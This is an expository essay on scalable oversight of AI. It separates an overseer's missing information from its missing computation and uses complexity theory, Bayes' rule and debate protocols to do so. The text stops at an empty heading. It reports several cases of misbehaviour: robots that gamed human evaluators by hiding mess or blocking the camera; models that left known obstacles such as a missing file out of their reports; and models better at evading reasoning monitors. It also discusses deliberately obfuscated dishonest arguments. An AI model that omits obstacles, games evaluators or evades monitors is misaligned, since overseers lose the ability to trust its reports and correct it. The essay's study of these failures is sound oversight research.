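# Missing information and missing computation in the oversight of AI systems

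## Overseers, certificates and what it means to check a claim

Overseeing an AI system means judging what it claims and does, so as to train it, correct it or decide how far to rely on it. The overseer may be a person, an institution or another AI model. Oversight becomes difficult when the system can do reasoning that the overseer lacks the time or skill to do, or when it has facts that the overseer has never seen. Theoretical computer science has a good account of how a weak party can check the claims of a much stronger one, and AI researchers have drawn on it to design oversight methods. That account deals mainly with missing reasoning, and it is far less clear how much of it applies when the overseer is missing facts.

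### Scalable oversight

The general problem is called scalable oversight. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early list of research problems, introduced it with the example of a robot that cleans an office. The user would like the robot to maximise something like "how happy would the user be after a few hours of inspecting the result?" Spending hours on every training example is impractical, so training has to rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot that sweeps the mess under a rug would pass that check, even though the user would be unhappy after a full inspection.

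Later definitions emphasize the gap in ability between overseer and system. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the task as supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes techniques that let less capable systems oversee and control more capable ones, which means the overseer need not be human.

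The essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that a person could usually understand any given action of an AI after a long enough investigation, but the AI takes too many actions for people to investigate them all. It treats actions that no human could ever understand as the less central case. Suppose an AI submits a change to a large program. To tell whether the change is good or slips in a security hole, a reviewer has to learn what the change was for, how the surrounding code works and what the AI's tests really test. Reviewers don't have time to do this for thousands of changes. On this view, scalable oversight aims to reach the same quality of judgement with less human time.

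Current practice seems to support this. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume to overwhelm human review long before AI output becomes too difficult for experts to follow. They also know of no documented case in which a leading lab uses a scalable oversight protocol in production.

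To test whether an overseer judged correctly, somebody has to know the right answer. Bowman and colleagues used a design called sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed. The model is better at the chosen task than the human participants but worse than experts, and the experts (or an answer key) are used only at the end, to mark the result. In their small trial, participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot that often made mistakes. One group answered specialised exam questions. The other had five minutes to answer questions about a story of about 5,000 words, which takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. People with the chatbot scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. These results are encouraging, but each task had only four participants, and they had no sure way to tell whether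 the chatbot had misled them on a given answer.

### Training on human feedback

An overseer's judgements matter because developers train models on them. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps. First, people rate or compare samples of a model's output. Next, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements. The developers then adjust the original model so that its outputs score highly with the reward model.

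*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) described a form of reinforcement learning in which a human overseer's comparisons of short segments of behaviour replace a score from the environment. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 such comparisons. The comparisons took less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours. A scoring formula that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a clumsier flip. RLHF is no longer the only training that follows a language model's initial training on text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as one component, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers.

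The backflip works as an example because almost anyone can recognise a good one without being able to write down what makes it good. RLHF relies on this difference between recognising good behaviour and specifying it. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require, has an exact version of the difference.

### Provers, verifiers and certificates

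In this theory, a prover with great computing power makes a claim, and a verifier with little computing power must decide whether to accept it. The prover need not be honest.

Suppose a delivery company has a table of the distances between 30 towns and wants a round trip that visits each town once and covers less than 2,000 kilometres. There are about 4.4 × 10³⁰ possible round trips. A computer that tried a billion per second would need around 10¹⁴ years to check them all, roughly ten thousand times the age of the universe. Cleverer methods are far faster on many road maps, but no known method stays fast on every map as the number of towns grows.

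A prover who claims that a short enough trip exists can supply a list of the towns in order. The verifier checks that each town appears once, looks up 30 distances, adds them and compares the total with 2,000. A patient person could do this by hand. The list is a certificate, which is material that the prover supplies with a claim so that the verifier can check the claim with less work than finding the answer would take.

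Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, gives the general definition. A class of yes-or-no problems called NP contains every set L for which there are a fixed number k and a fast checking procedure R such that, for every problem w,

w ∈ L ⇔ there is a y with |y| ≤ |w|ᵏ for which R(w, y) holds.

In the delivery example, w is the distance table and the 2,000-kilometre limit, and L is the set of all such problems whose answer is yes. The certificate is y, and the bars stand for length. The condition on |y| keeps the certificate short enough to read. "Fast" means in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input.

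The double arrow combines two guarantees. The left-to-right direction is completeness, which means that if the answer is yes, some certificate will pass, so a prover with a true claim can get it accepted. The right-to-left direction is soundness, which means that if any certificate passes, the answer is yes, so a false claim fails whatever the prover offers in support. A verifier must have both to be useful, since one that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound.

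Soundness makes the picture attractive to people who worry about AI. It holds even against a malicious prover of unlimited intelligence, because such a prover still cannot produce a 1,900-kilometre trip on a map that has none. The verifier does not need to know how the prover found the list or why it is offering it.

The guarantees have limits. If a certificate fails, the claim may still be true, because a better certificate may exist. A problem with short certificates for "yes" may also lack short certificates for "no". If the prover claims that *no* trip under 2,000 kilometres exists, it has no obvious certificate to offer. Cook reports that for the hardest problems in NP, including this one, complexity theorists doubt that short certificates for "no" exist in general. Some problems have short certificates for both answers. For example, 8,051 has a divisor between 1 and 90, and the certificate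 is 83, which the verifier can confirm with one division. It has no divisor between 1 and 80, and the certificate is the full factorisation, 83 × 97. Once the verifier has checked that both factors are prime, no divisor between 1 and 83 is possible.

Many proof systems let the verifier make random choices and slightly relax the guarantees. Completeness then means that a true claim passes with high probability, and soundness means that a false one passes with low probability, whatever the prover does. The small risk of error seldom matters because the verifier can repeat the test. If a false claim passes one round at most half the time, it passes twenty independent rounds less than once in a million. Interactive proofs, in which the verifier also questions the prover, have guarantees of this kind.

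### Why checking can be so much cheaper than finding

A certificate spares the verifier the search. Someone searching for a short round trip has to deal with all the candidates in some way, while the checker has to look at only one. Going from thirty towns to thirty-one multiplies the number of round trips by thirty but lengthens the check by only one addition.

The most famous open question in the subject is whether this gap is real or exists only because no one has found better algorithms. Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* describes P as the problems whose answers are easy to find and NP as those whose answers are easy to check. Every problem in P is also in NP, and the question is whether the two classes are the same. On December 3, 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* described the question as still open and reported that researchers generally expect the classes to be different.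 If they are wrong, a verifier could in principle find certificates itself in polynomial time, and would need a prover much less.

In mathematics, AI systems already act as provers. A fully formal proof is a certificate because a simple program can check it line by line. Quanta Magazine reports that in late November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI proof that two complexity classes, VP and VNP, differ, which settled a conjecture from 1979. The proofs came with verification in Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Someone who distrusts both companies and both models can still accept the result, provided that the formal statement Lean checked faithfully expresses the conjecture.

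Most tasks people give AI systems have no such checker. The verifier is then a human rater, or a model that imitates one, and raters are far from sound. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which human evaluators missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries, despite having unlimited time. Training makes this worse than the error rate alone would suggest, because a reward model learns what people approve of, and training then pushes the system towards whatever wins approval, even where approval and quality differ.

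### Weighing evidence that falls short of proof

An overseer without a sound check still has evidence, and Bayes' rule describes how much a piece of evidence should change its confidence in a claim. The rule is easiest to use in odds form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) defines the odds of a hypothesis as its probability divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is false. The new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio.

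Say that one in ten of an AI's code changes contains a serious flaw, which makes the odds of a flaw 1 to 9. An automatic scanner raises an alarm on 80% of flawed changes and on 10% of sound ones. When the alarm goes off on a particular change, the odds of a flaw become

1/9 × 0.80/0.10 = 8/9,

or a probability of 8/17, about 47%. The alarm multiplied the odds by eight, and even so the change is slightly more likely to be sound than flawed, because flaws were rare to begin with.

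If a system is as likely to produce a reassuring report when its work is bad as when it is good, the report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change an overseer's odds that the work is good. This is easy to forget when the report is long, detailed and confident.

A pass from the verifier is also evidence for a claim. Its likelihood ratio is the chance that a true claim passes divided by the chance that a false one does. Completeness keeps the numerator high, assuming that a prover with a true claim supplies the certificate, and soundness keeps the denominator low. For the delivery route, the denominator is zero, so a pass proves the claim. If a rater approves 90% of good answers and 60% of bad ones, the ratio is only 1.5.

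### A verifier that cannot see the problem

In all of the mathematical examples, the verifier is slow but has all the information about the problem, such as the distance table or the number 8,051. The human evaluators in the 2017 experiments sometimes lacked information they needed. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object while evaluators judged it on video. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth.

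The delivery company could be in the same position. Suppose only the prover has seen the distance table, and it gives the verifier a route and 30 distances that add up to 1,900 kilometres. The verifier can check the sum, but that doesn't show whether the distances are correct, so it still doesn't know how long the trip is.

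## Missing computation and missing information defined

With unlimited time, the delivery company's verifier could find the answer alone, but only by using the distance table.

An overseer is missing computation if unlimited calculation or search, by hand or by machine, would let it answer the question from the evidence it already has. It is missing information if its evidence would be exactly the same in two possible worlds where the question has different right answers. Evidence here means everything the overseer can consult without depending on the AI, including documents it has not yet read. The AI's own assurances do not count, because a dishonest AI could give the same ones in both worlds.

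### Worlds, observations and targets

A little notation makes the tests exact. Let W be the set of worlds that the overseer's background knowledge leaves open. An observation function O gives everything the overseer would hold in each world w, written O(w). A target function T gives the right answer in that world, T(w). Two worlds u and v are indistinguishable for the question at hand when

O(u) = O(v) but T(u) ≠ T(v).

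If W contains no such pair, the overseer's information always determines the answer, so there is a function f with T(w) = f(O(w)) for every world w. If the overseer doesn't have time to work out f, it is missing computation.

If W does contain such a pair, no f exists. Any rule for answering receives the same input in u and v, so it gives the same output in both, and that output is wrong in at least one.

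A shortage of information becomes an informational asymmetry when the AI has the information the overseer lacks. Formally, this means A(u) ≠ A(v) for some indistinguishable pair of worlds u and v, where A(w) is the information the AI has in world w. If the AI cannot tell u from v either, it has nothing to report or hide. A computational asymmetry exists when the AI can compute f in the time available and the overseer can't.

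One task can involve both missing information and missing computation. An auditor may be missing one invoice and also lack the time to read the other 40,000. Finding the missing invoice would not give the auditor time to read the rest.

### The factors of 8,633 and the vaccine refrigerator

The prime factors of 8,633 are 89 and 97. The number alone determines them, so someone who doesn't know them can find them by dividing by each prime in order. The twenty-fourth prime, 89, works. For a number hundreds of digits long, this search could take longer than any computer would last, but the question would still be computational because the digits would still determine the factors.

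Suppose a clinic must keep its vaccines cold, and the refrigerator's logger records the temperature once a day, at eight in the morning. The power fails on 10% of nights. If it fails at midnight and comes back at four, the refrigerator is cold again by eight, so the log reads 4°C whether or not the power failed. An overseer who has only the log wants to know whether the power failed on a given night.

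Someone who always answers "no failure" is wrong 10% of the time, and no other rule does better. Consider a rule that answers "failure" with probability q whenever the log reads 4°C. It errs if the power failed and it answers "no failure", or if the power held and it answers "failure". Its error rate is

0.1 × (1 − q) + 0.9 × q = 0.1 + 0.8q,

which is smallest at q = 0, where it equals 10%. Computing speed appears nowhere in this calculation. In the terms of Bayes' rule, the log has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the odds of a failure stay at 1 to 9.

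An overseer's degree of uncertainty does not show whether it lacks information or computation. About one in nine whole numbers near 8,633 is prime, so someone who has no time to divide and always guesses "not prime" is wrong about 11% of the time, much like the reader of the log. But 24 divisions are enough to settle whether 8,633 is prime, while the doubt about the refrigerator remains until someone obtains a new fact, such as a temperature reading from 3 a.m.

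### The radius of information

The field of information-based complexity measures how much information is missing when the answer is a number and the data are partial, such as when estimating the area under a curve from a few points on it. Joseph Traub, Grzegorz Wasilkowski and Henryk Woźniakowski set out the theory in *Information-Based Complexity* (1988). The theory's central quantity is the radius of information, the smallest error that any algorithm can guarantee from the given data.

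To find the radius, take some data y and collect the right answers from all the worlds that would produce y:

S(y) = {T(w) : O(w) = y}.

The radius of this set is the smallest r for which some single number lies within r of every member. The radius of information, r(O), is the largest such radius over all the data that could turn up. An algorithm φ turns data into an answer, and its guaranteed error is its largest error in any world. The result is then

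min over φ of ( max over w of |T(w) − φ(O(w))| ) = r(O).

(Strictly, the minimum and maximum may be limits that no single algorithm or world reaches.)

The proof starts from the fact that an algorithm receives only y, so it must give the same answer for every world that fits y. Its best choice is the centre of S(y), which is never off by more than the radius, because any other answer is at least that far from some member of S(y). The formula doesn't limit how long φ may run, so a faster computer cannot lower the radius. If the radius is zero, the data determine the answer, and any remaining shortage is computational.

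For example, suppose a cold room's temperature can't change by more than 1°C per hour. The overseer wants the average temperature over 24 hours and has four readings, taken at hours 3, 9, 15 and 21. All four are 4°C. Halfway between two readings, the room could have been up to 3°C warmer or colder than that, so the true average could be anywhere from 2.5°C to 5.5°C. The best answer is 4°C, which could be wrong by up to 1.5°C. With n readings spaced in the same way, this maximum error, the radius, is 6/n degrees.

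The timing of the readings matters too. One reading at hour 12 gives a radius of 6°C, while one at hour 24 gives 12°C.

These figures are for the worst case. The field also has an average-case version, which weights each world by its probability. The 10% error for the refrigerator is an average-case figure for a yes-or-no answer.

Information-based complexity also separates the cost of getting data from the cost of combining them. Say that each reading costs c and each arithmetic operation costs 1. A method that takes n readings and performs k operations then costs

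cn + k.

It takes 60 readings to guarantee the cold room's average to within 0.1°C, because 6/60 = 0.1. Averaging them takes 59 additions and one division, so the total is 60c + 60. A better algorithm might reduce the second term, but every algorithm needs the 60 readings that make up the first. In the factoring problem, the first term is zero because the overseer already has the number.

An overseer with a limited budget can use this separation to decide how to spend it. If the radius is larger than the error the overseer can tolerate, more reviewers or a stronger AI judge will not help until someone takes more readings. If the radius is already small enough, more readings would waste money that should go to analysis.

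### Observations, context and learned facts

An AI can be better informed than its overseer in several ways. A pharmacist might, for example, oversee an AI system that runs a clinic's refrigerators.

The AI may have *observations* that the pharmacist lacks. If it tracks the electric current to each refrigerator, it has a record of the current falling to zero at midnight, while the pharmacist has only the morning log. Coding agents are often in this position because they receive the output of every command they run, but the user may read only a summary.

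It may also have *context*, meaning background to the case that changes what the observations mean or what the right decision is. Suppose a nurse moved the vaccines to another refrigerator at eleven in the evening and told the AI. The power did fail, but the vaccines don't need to be thrown away. A pharmacist who had the complete electrical record but hadn't heard from the nurse would destroy good vaccines.

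*Learned facts* are general knowledge that the AI has picked up in training. It might have learned, for example, that one vaccine spoils after a few hours of warmth while a similar one lasts for days. The pharmacist could not work this out from the log, even with unlimited time. If a handbook on the shelf lists the figures, the pharmacist counts as already having them under the test, and needs only the time to look them up. The pharmacist is worse off if the AI found the pattern in thousands of records and nobody has written it down. Such patterns fit the two tests least well, since someone with the same records and unlimited time could have found them too.

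### Lower skill and vague goals

An overseer can lack information without being less skilled than the AI. A pharmacist with thirty years of experience who has only the morning log will be wrong on 10% of nights, and so will a trainee who makes the same guess. By contrast, a chess beginner who can see every piece on the board but doesn't know who is winning is missing only computation.

Skill, in the ordinary sense, combines computation and information. A radiologist may read a scan better than a layperson partly by reasoning better about the image and partly by remembering thousands of earlier scans. In the trial by Bowman and colleagues, the people with the long story lacked time, while those with the exam questions probably also lacked learned facts. A good result on one of these tasks is therefore only weak evidence that the same help would work on the other.

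Sometimes an overseer has all the facts and time it needs and still can't judge, because nobody has settled what counts as a right answer. In the notation above, W and O are in place but T is missing. If the clinic has no rule for how much strength a vaccine may lose before it becomes unusable, "Is this batch good enough?" has no definite answer yet. The clinic has to choose a rule, because a new sensor or a faster computer won't settle the question.

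The office-cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* does not have this problem. Its target is fairly definite, since it is how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but measuring it takes a lot of the user's time. In other cases, the AI lacks information because the user knows exactly what they want but has not said so.

### Two cases from late 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers by an AI model. About 45% of them came with code for the proof checker Lean, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such code. Whether a theorem follows from its axioms and definitions doesn't depend on anything OpenAI could be withholding, so a reader who doubts one of the proofs is missing computation. OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers, all without Lean code, because of a sign error that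 a patient enough reader could have found in the papers themselves.

Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, which arises because no researcher can check everything personally. The proof assistant Lean eases this bottleneck, but readers still have some work to do.

Someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. For example, Xena gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for n of at least 3. Lean accepts the attempt as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would therefore never accept a proof of it.

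A reader who knows Lean can spot that mistake quickly, but other statements take far longer to read. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard mathematics library.

The code may also prove less than the paper claims. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, and anyone can find the gap by comparing the paper with the code.

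The code also has to run. Anthropic asked the blog's author to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which was 13 million lines long, but the author's computer ran out of memory. The code compiled after Anthropic lent the author a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, so the obstacle was literally a shortage of computation.

The checker can also have faults. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) responds to bugs found in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs. Users can now recheck a proof with four additional kernels. One of them comes with a proof that its checking method is consistent, and it checks Lean's whole mathematics library in about 100 seconds. A bug could still go undetected by all of the kernels, but a sceptic can reduce the risk by running more programs on the same files, without asking OpenAI for anything.

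The same papers also raise informational questions. Whether a person edited a manuscript before OpenAI posted it is a fact about the paper's history, which a reader could not learn from the finished text, however long they studied it. The tests classify questions, so one document can raise both kinds.

OpenAI's next models are a contrasting case. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews their system card, the safety report OpenAI published with the two models in November 2026. On most alignment tests they performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives a missing file as an example of one.

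An example shows why this is a different kind of problem. A manager asks Astra for last year's total sales, using spreadsheets from three regional offices. In the first case, all three files are there and the total is 4.2 million. In the second, the northern office's file is missing, and Astra fills the gap with an estimate, also gets 4.2 million, and doesn't mention the estimate. The manager receives the same report in both cases but should rely on it only in the first. Checking the addition again or giving the report to a stronger model won't help, because the report doesn't show whether a file was missing. Astra has that information because it tried to open the file and failed.

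The manager could settle the matter by looking in the folder. Missing information can be very easy to get, while some missing computation, such as factoring a large enough number, is infeasible for everyone. But if the report doesn't mention an obstacle, the manager has no reason to look in that folder rather than anywhere else. Checking everything that could have gone wrong would use up much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

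A tester can count such omissions only if they know about the obstacle some other way, for instance because they deleted the file before the task began. OpenAI reports that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. Users could also find the missing fact in the model's written reasoning, if it mentions the file there. But Mowshowitz notes that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read this reasoning.

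## What complexity-theoretic oversight assumes the overseer can see

Complexity theorists have proved several theorems in which a weak verifier reaches the right answer with help from provers it doesn't trust. In all of these theorems, the verifier can look at the facts of the case. The theorems differ in how many facts it has to look at and when.

### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a verifier questions a single prover about a problem x. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) defines it as a protocol on a "common input", so both parties have x. The verifier bases its verdict on x, the messages and its own random choices. For the delivery company, x would be the distance table.

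The best-known theorem about these proofs is IP = PSPACE, which Adi Shamir published in 1992. IP is the class of problems that have an interactive proof with a polynomial-time verifier. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. A fast verifier can therefore check the result of a computation that runs for exponentially many steps.

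The proof of the theorem rewrites the computation as a polynomial, a formula made of additions and multiplications. The verifier asks for the polynomial's values at random points. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so a prover who lies in one round almost always has to lie again in the next. In the last round, the verifier uses x to compute one value itself and compares it with the prover's.

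That last step requires a formula, and many real tasks don't have one. In complexity theory, an oracle is a black box that answers any question in one step without showing how. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, note that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that may consult an oracle.

Suppose a verifier must determine whether an even number of 10,000 records contain a mistake, and can read the records only by querying an oracle. Adding or removing a mistake in one record can reverse the result, so the verifier would have to look up all 10,000. Chen and colleagues report a 2025 proof, by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, that no single-prover method works efficiently for all computations of this sort. Chen and colleagues' own protocols are efficient in special cases, such as when a small fraction of wrong answers to oracle queries can't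 change the result. Even then, the verifier spot-checks some answers with the oracle.

### Debate before a polynomial-time judge

A second prover removes the need for a formula. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge, who declares one of them the winner. In the mathematical version, the judge is a polynomial-time procedure H, and the answer to a question q is yes exactly when

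∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

The first debater, Alice, chooses x₀, x₂ and so on, while her opponent, Bob, chooses x₁, x₃ and so on. Alice wins if she has an opening statement she can defend against every reply. The theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a judge H for which perfect play gives the right answer.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. She gives 15 below 50, which is correct, and 11 from 50 to 99, which is one too many. Bob picks the second half, Alice has to split that, and they continue. After seven splits, she is defending the claim that 91 is prime. The judge finds that 91 = 7 × 13 and rules for Bob, having only had to add a few numbers and test whether one was prime.

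The judge could test 91 because anyone can do arithmetic on a number they have been given. In the formula, too, H receives the question q along with the arguments. Some questions are too large for a person to read, such as one about a 10-gigapixel photograph of the sky, so Irving and colleagues let the debaters reveal small parts of q as they argue. They write that debate "only works if this revealed context cannot be a lie". Their example is a coin flip, which two debaters can't usefully argue about if nobody shows the judge the coin.

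### Cross-examination

The 2018 theorem lets both debaters have unlimited computing power, which no AI system has. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed debates in 2023 that an honest debater can win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited time. Their simplest protocol uses cross-examination and has three steps:

1. Alice writes out the whole computation, line by line, ending with her answer.
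2. Bob points to one line that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks whether that line follows from the earlier lines it uses. If the line reports an answer from the oracle, the judge puts the same question to the oracle. Alice wins if the line is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

If Alice's answer is false, at least one line must be wrong, and Bob can find it by redoing the computation. If her answer and her working are correct, any line Bob chooses will pass. The computation may have a million lines, but the judge checks only one and consults the oracle at most once.

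*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function f as the smallest number of bits a judge can read, from the debate or the input x, and still always reach the right verdict.

Their upper bound applies to any function that a circuit can compute. A circuit here is a network of simple gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate and Bob names a gate. With s gates, the judge reads log₂ s bits to learn which gate Bob means, one bit for Alice's claimed output, and two bits for that gate's inputs. The total is at most

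log₂ s + 3

bits, with s rounded up to a power of two. A circuit with a trillion gates needs 43.

The paper's main theorem is that O(log n) bits, meaning at most some constant times log n, suffice exactly for the functions in PSPACE/poly, where n is the length of the input. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE plus a polynomial-length table of advice, which may depend on n but not on the particular input. The paper gives a figure of around 20 bits for a million-bit input, but that is the lower bound for a function that depends on every input bit, and the constant can make the true figure a few times larger.

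### A debate that turns on one bit

Those few bits have to include some of the input. A function small enough to check by hand shows why:

f = (x₁ OR x₂) AND (x₃ OR x₄).

The circuit has three gates. Gate 1 computes x₁ OR x₂, gate 2 computes x₃ OR x₄, and gate 3 combines them with AND. On the input 1000, gate 2 outputs 0, so f = 0. On 1010, both OR gates output 1, so f = 1. Alice always argues that f = 0 and Bob always argues that f = 1.

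| Input | Alice's values for gates 1, 2, 3 | Bob's challenge | x₃ and x₄ | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1, 0, 0 | gate 2 | 0 and 0 | f = 0, Alice wins |
| 1010 | 1, 0, 0 | gate 2 | 1 and 0 | f = 1, Bob wins |

When the input is 1000, Alice is honest and Bob is bluffing, but when it is 1010, Alice lies about gate 2 and Bob catches her. The debates are identical, so the two cases differ only in x₃. The judge reads five bits: two to learn which gate Bob chose, one for Alice's value, and two for x₃ and x₄.

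Suppose the judge can't read x₃. The judge then can't tell the two inputs apart, so any verdict on this debate is wrong for one of them. Alice can claim that x₃ is 0 and Bob that it is 1, but they would make the same claims on either input.

The judge can still answer correctly in five of the eight possible settings of the other three bits, because x₃ makes no difference in those. For instance, if x₄ is 1, gate 2 outputs 1 whatever x₃ is. In the remaining three settings, f equals x₃. If all inputs are equally likely, a judge who guesses in those three is wrong 3/16 of the time overall, or about 19%. The judge also learns from the debate which fact is missing. In a task with a million inputs, that could be very useful to an overseer who is able to look at one of them.

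Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen at every position in a larger input. If f depends on every bit of its input, then for each bit there are two inputs that differ only in that bit, have different right answers and can produce the same debate. They use this to show that reading bits at random barely reduces the number a judge needs, which is still at least log₂ n − 3.

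### What the human-judgement oracle stands for

For most tasks people give to AI systems, no input string contains all the relevant facts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate therefore models access to these facts with an oracle. The oracle represents human judgement and any other outside feedback, such as search results, camera and sensor observations, and the output of other programs.

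The paper's example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher's instructions include searching for studies, leaving out any with clear methodological flaws, and running a statistical analysis. The analysis is ordinary computation, but the oracle is needed to answer what the search returned and whether a study has a clear flaw. Alice predicts the oracle's answers while carrying out the instructions. The judge consults the real oracle, for example by asking human raters, only when Bob disputes one of her predictions.

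This arrangement saves a great deal of human time, but the judge must be able to get an answer to whichever question Bob picks, and that answer must come from the oracle rather than from a debater. The theorem also *defines* the right verdict as the one the researcher's instructions would produce if this oracle answered every question.

That definition matters when the raters or sensors are wrong. Suppose the raters all overlook a certain statistical mistake. Alice includes a study that contains it, Bob objects, and the raters side with Alice. Under the theorem, Alice is the honest debater because she correctly predicted what the raters would say. Similarly, if a temperature logger is stuck at 4°C, a debater who correctly reports that the vaccines got warm will lose. The debate gives the same answer as unlimited access to those raters and sensors would, including their mistakes.

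Raters also disagree, so the 2023 paper has a second version of its protocol in which the oracle's answers are random. Alice might state that there is a 3/4 chance that a rater would call a study flawed. If Bob disputes the figure, the judge asks many raters and compares the proportion who call it flawed with 3/4. For this to work, small errors in the probabilities must not add up to a large error in the result. They would add up in a plan that fails if any one of 1,000 judgements goes against it. If each judgement independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of going wrong, the plan will fail about 63% of the time.

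The theorem limits this effect with a number K. If each of the oracle's probabilities changes by at most some small amount, the probability of a yes at the end may change by at most K times that amount. The judge then needs a number of samples proportional to K², regardless of how long the computation is. That number is large even for K = 1, where the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million samples of the disputed answer. The result is therefore more useful for showing how the number of samples grows than for estimating how many a real debate would need.

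Random disagreement averages out over enough raters, but a mistake they all share doesn't. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate could cope with an oracle that is wrong on some questions. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, relies on the instructions to handle such errors. The theory assumes that the full computation is safe when run with the actual human answers, including their systematic errors as well as their noise. The instructions could, for example, ask for three different kinds of evidence on each important point and go with the majority, which would help if the errors in the three kinds are unrelated.

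Sometimes the judge has no way to check a claim. Suppose Alice writes that a database search returned 14 trials, Bob says it returned 15, and the judge has no access to the database. A judge who sides with Alice in such cases lets a dishonest Alice make false claims about anything the judge can't check. If the judge sides with Bob, a dishonest Bob can defeat any correct answer that relies on such a search. Refusing to decide is safer, but it leaves the question unanswered.

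### Obfuscated arguments

A debate can also fail when the judge can see every fact. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debates between people on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was false, but neither knew which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

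They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it *is* prime and splits the claim in two: it has no prime factor below some number X, and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one half is false, but she would have to be able to factor the number to say with certainty which one, for any X.

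This is a shortage of computation. The same is true of factoring 8,633, where everyone in the debate can read the number and only the work of finding its factors is missing, whereas the judge who never sees the coin lacks information.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA argument itself would fool a judge, because an honest debater could explain that testing for primes is much easier than factoring. They had more trouble with the physics arguments, which looked like honest ones. A long honest argument can also depend on every step, and the other side can always say there must be a mistake somewhere. Checking individual steps rarely helps the judge tell the two arguments apart, because every step of the honest argument is right and so is almost every step of the dishonest one. With one flaw in a million steps, a judge who checks 1,000 of them at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it.

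The cross-examination protocol avoids the problem by making Alice write out every step in a form that a person could judge, so that Bob can check each one. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that the written argument could be far too long to produce, because an AI may reach its answer with learned shortcuts that take many more steps to justify to a person. Suppose that an argument has 1,000 steps and each takes another 1,000 to justify. A full transcript would have about a million steps. If Alice expands only the step that Bob challenges, she writes about 2,000. But Bob then has to choose a step before he has seen the reasoning behind it, so the flaw survives if he can't tell which step is wrong.

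### Prover-estimator debate

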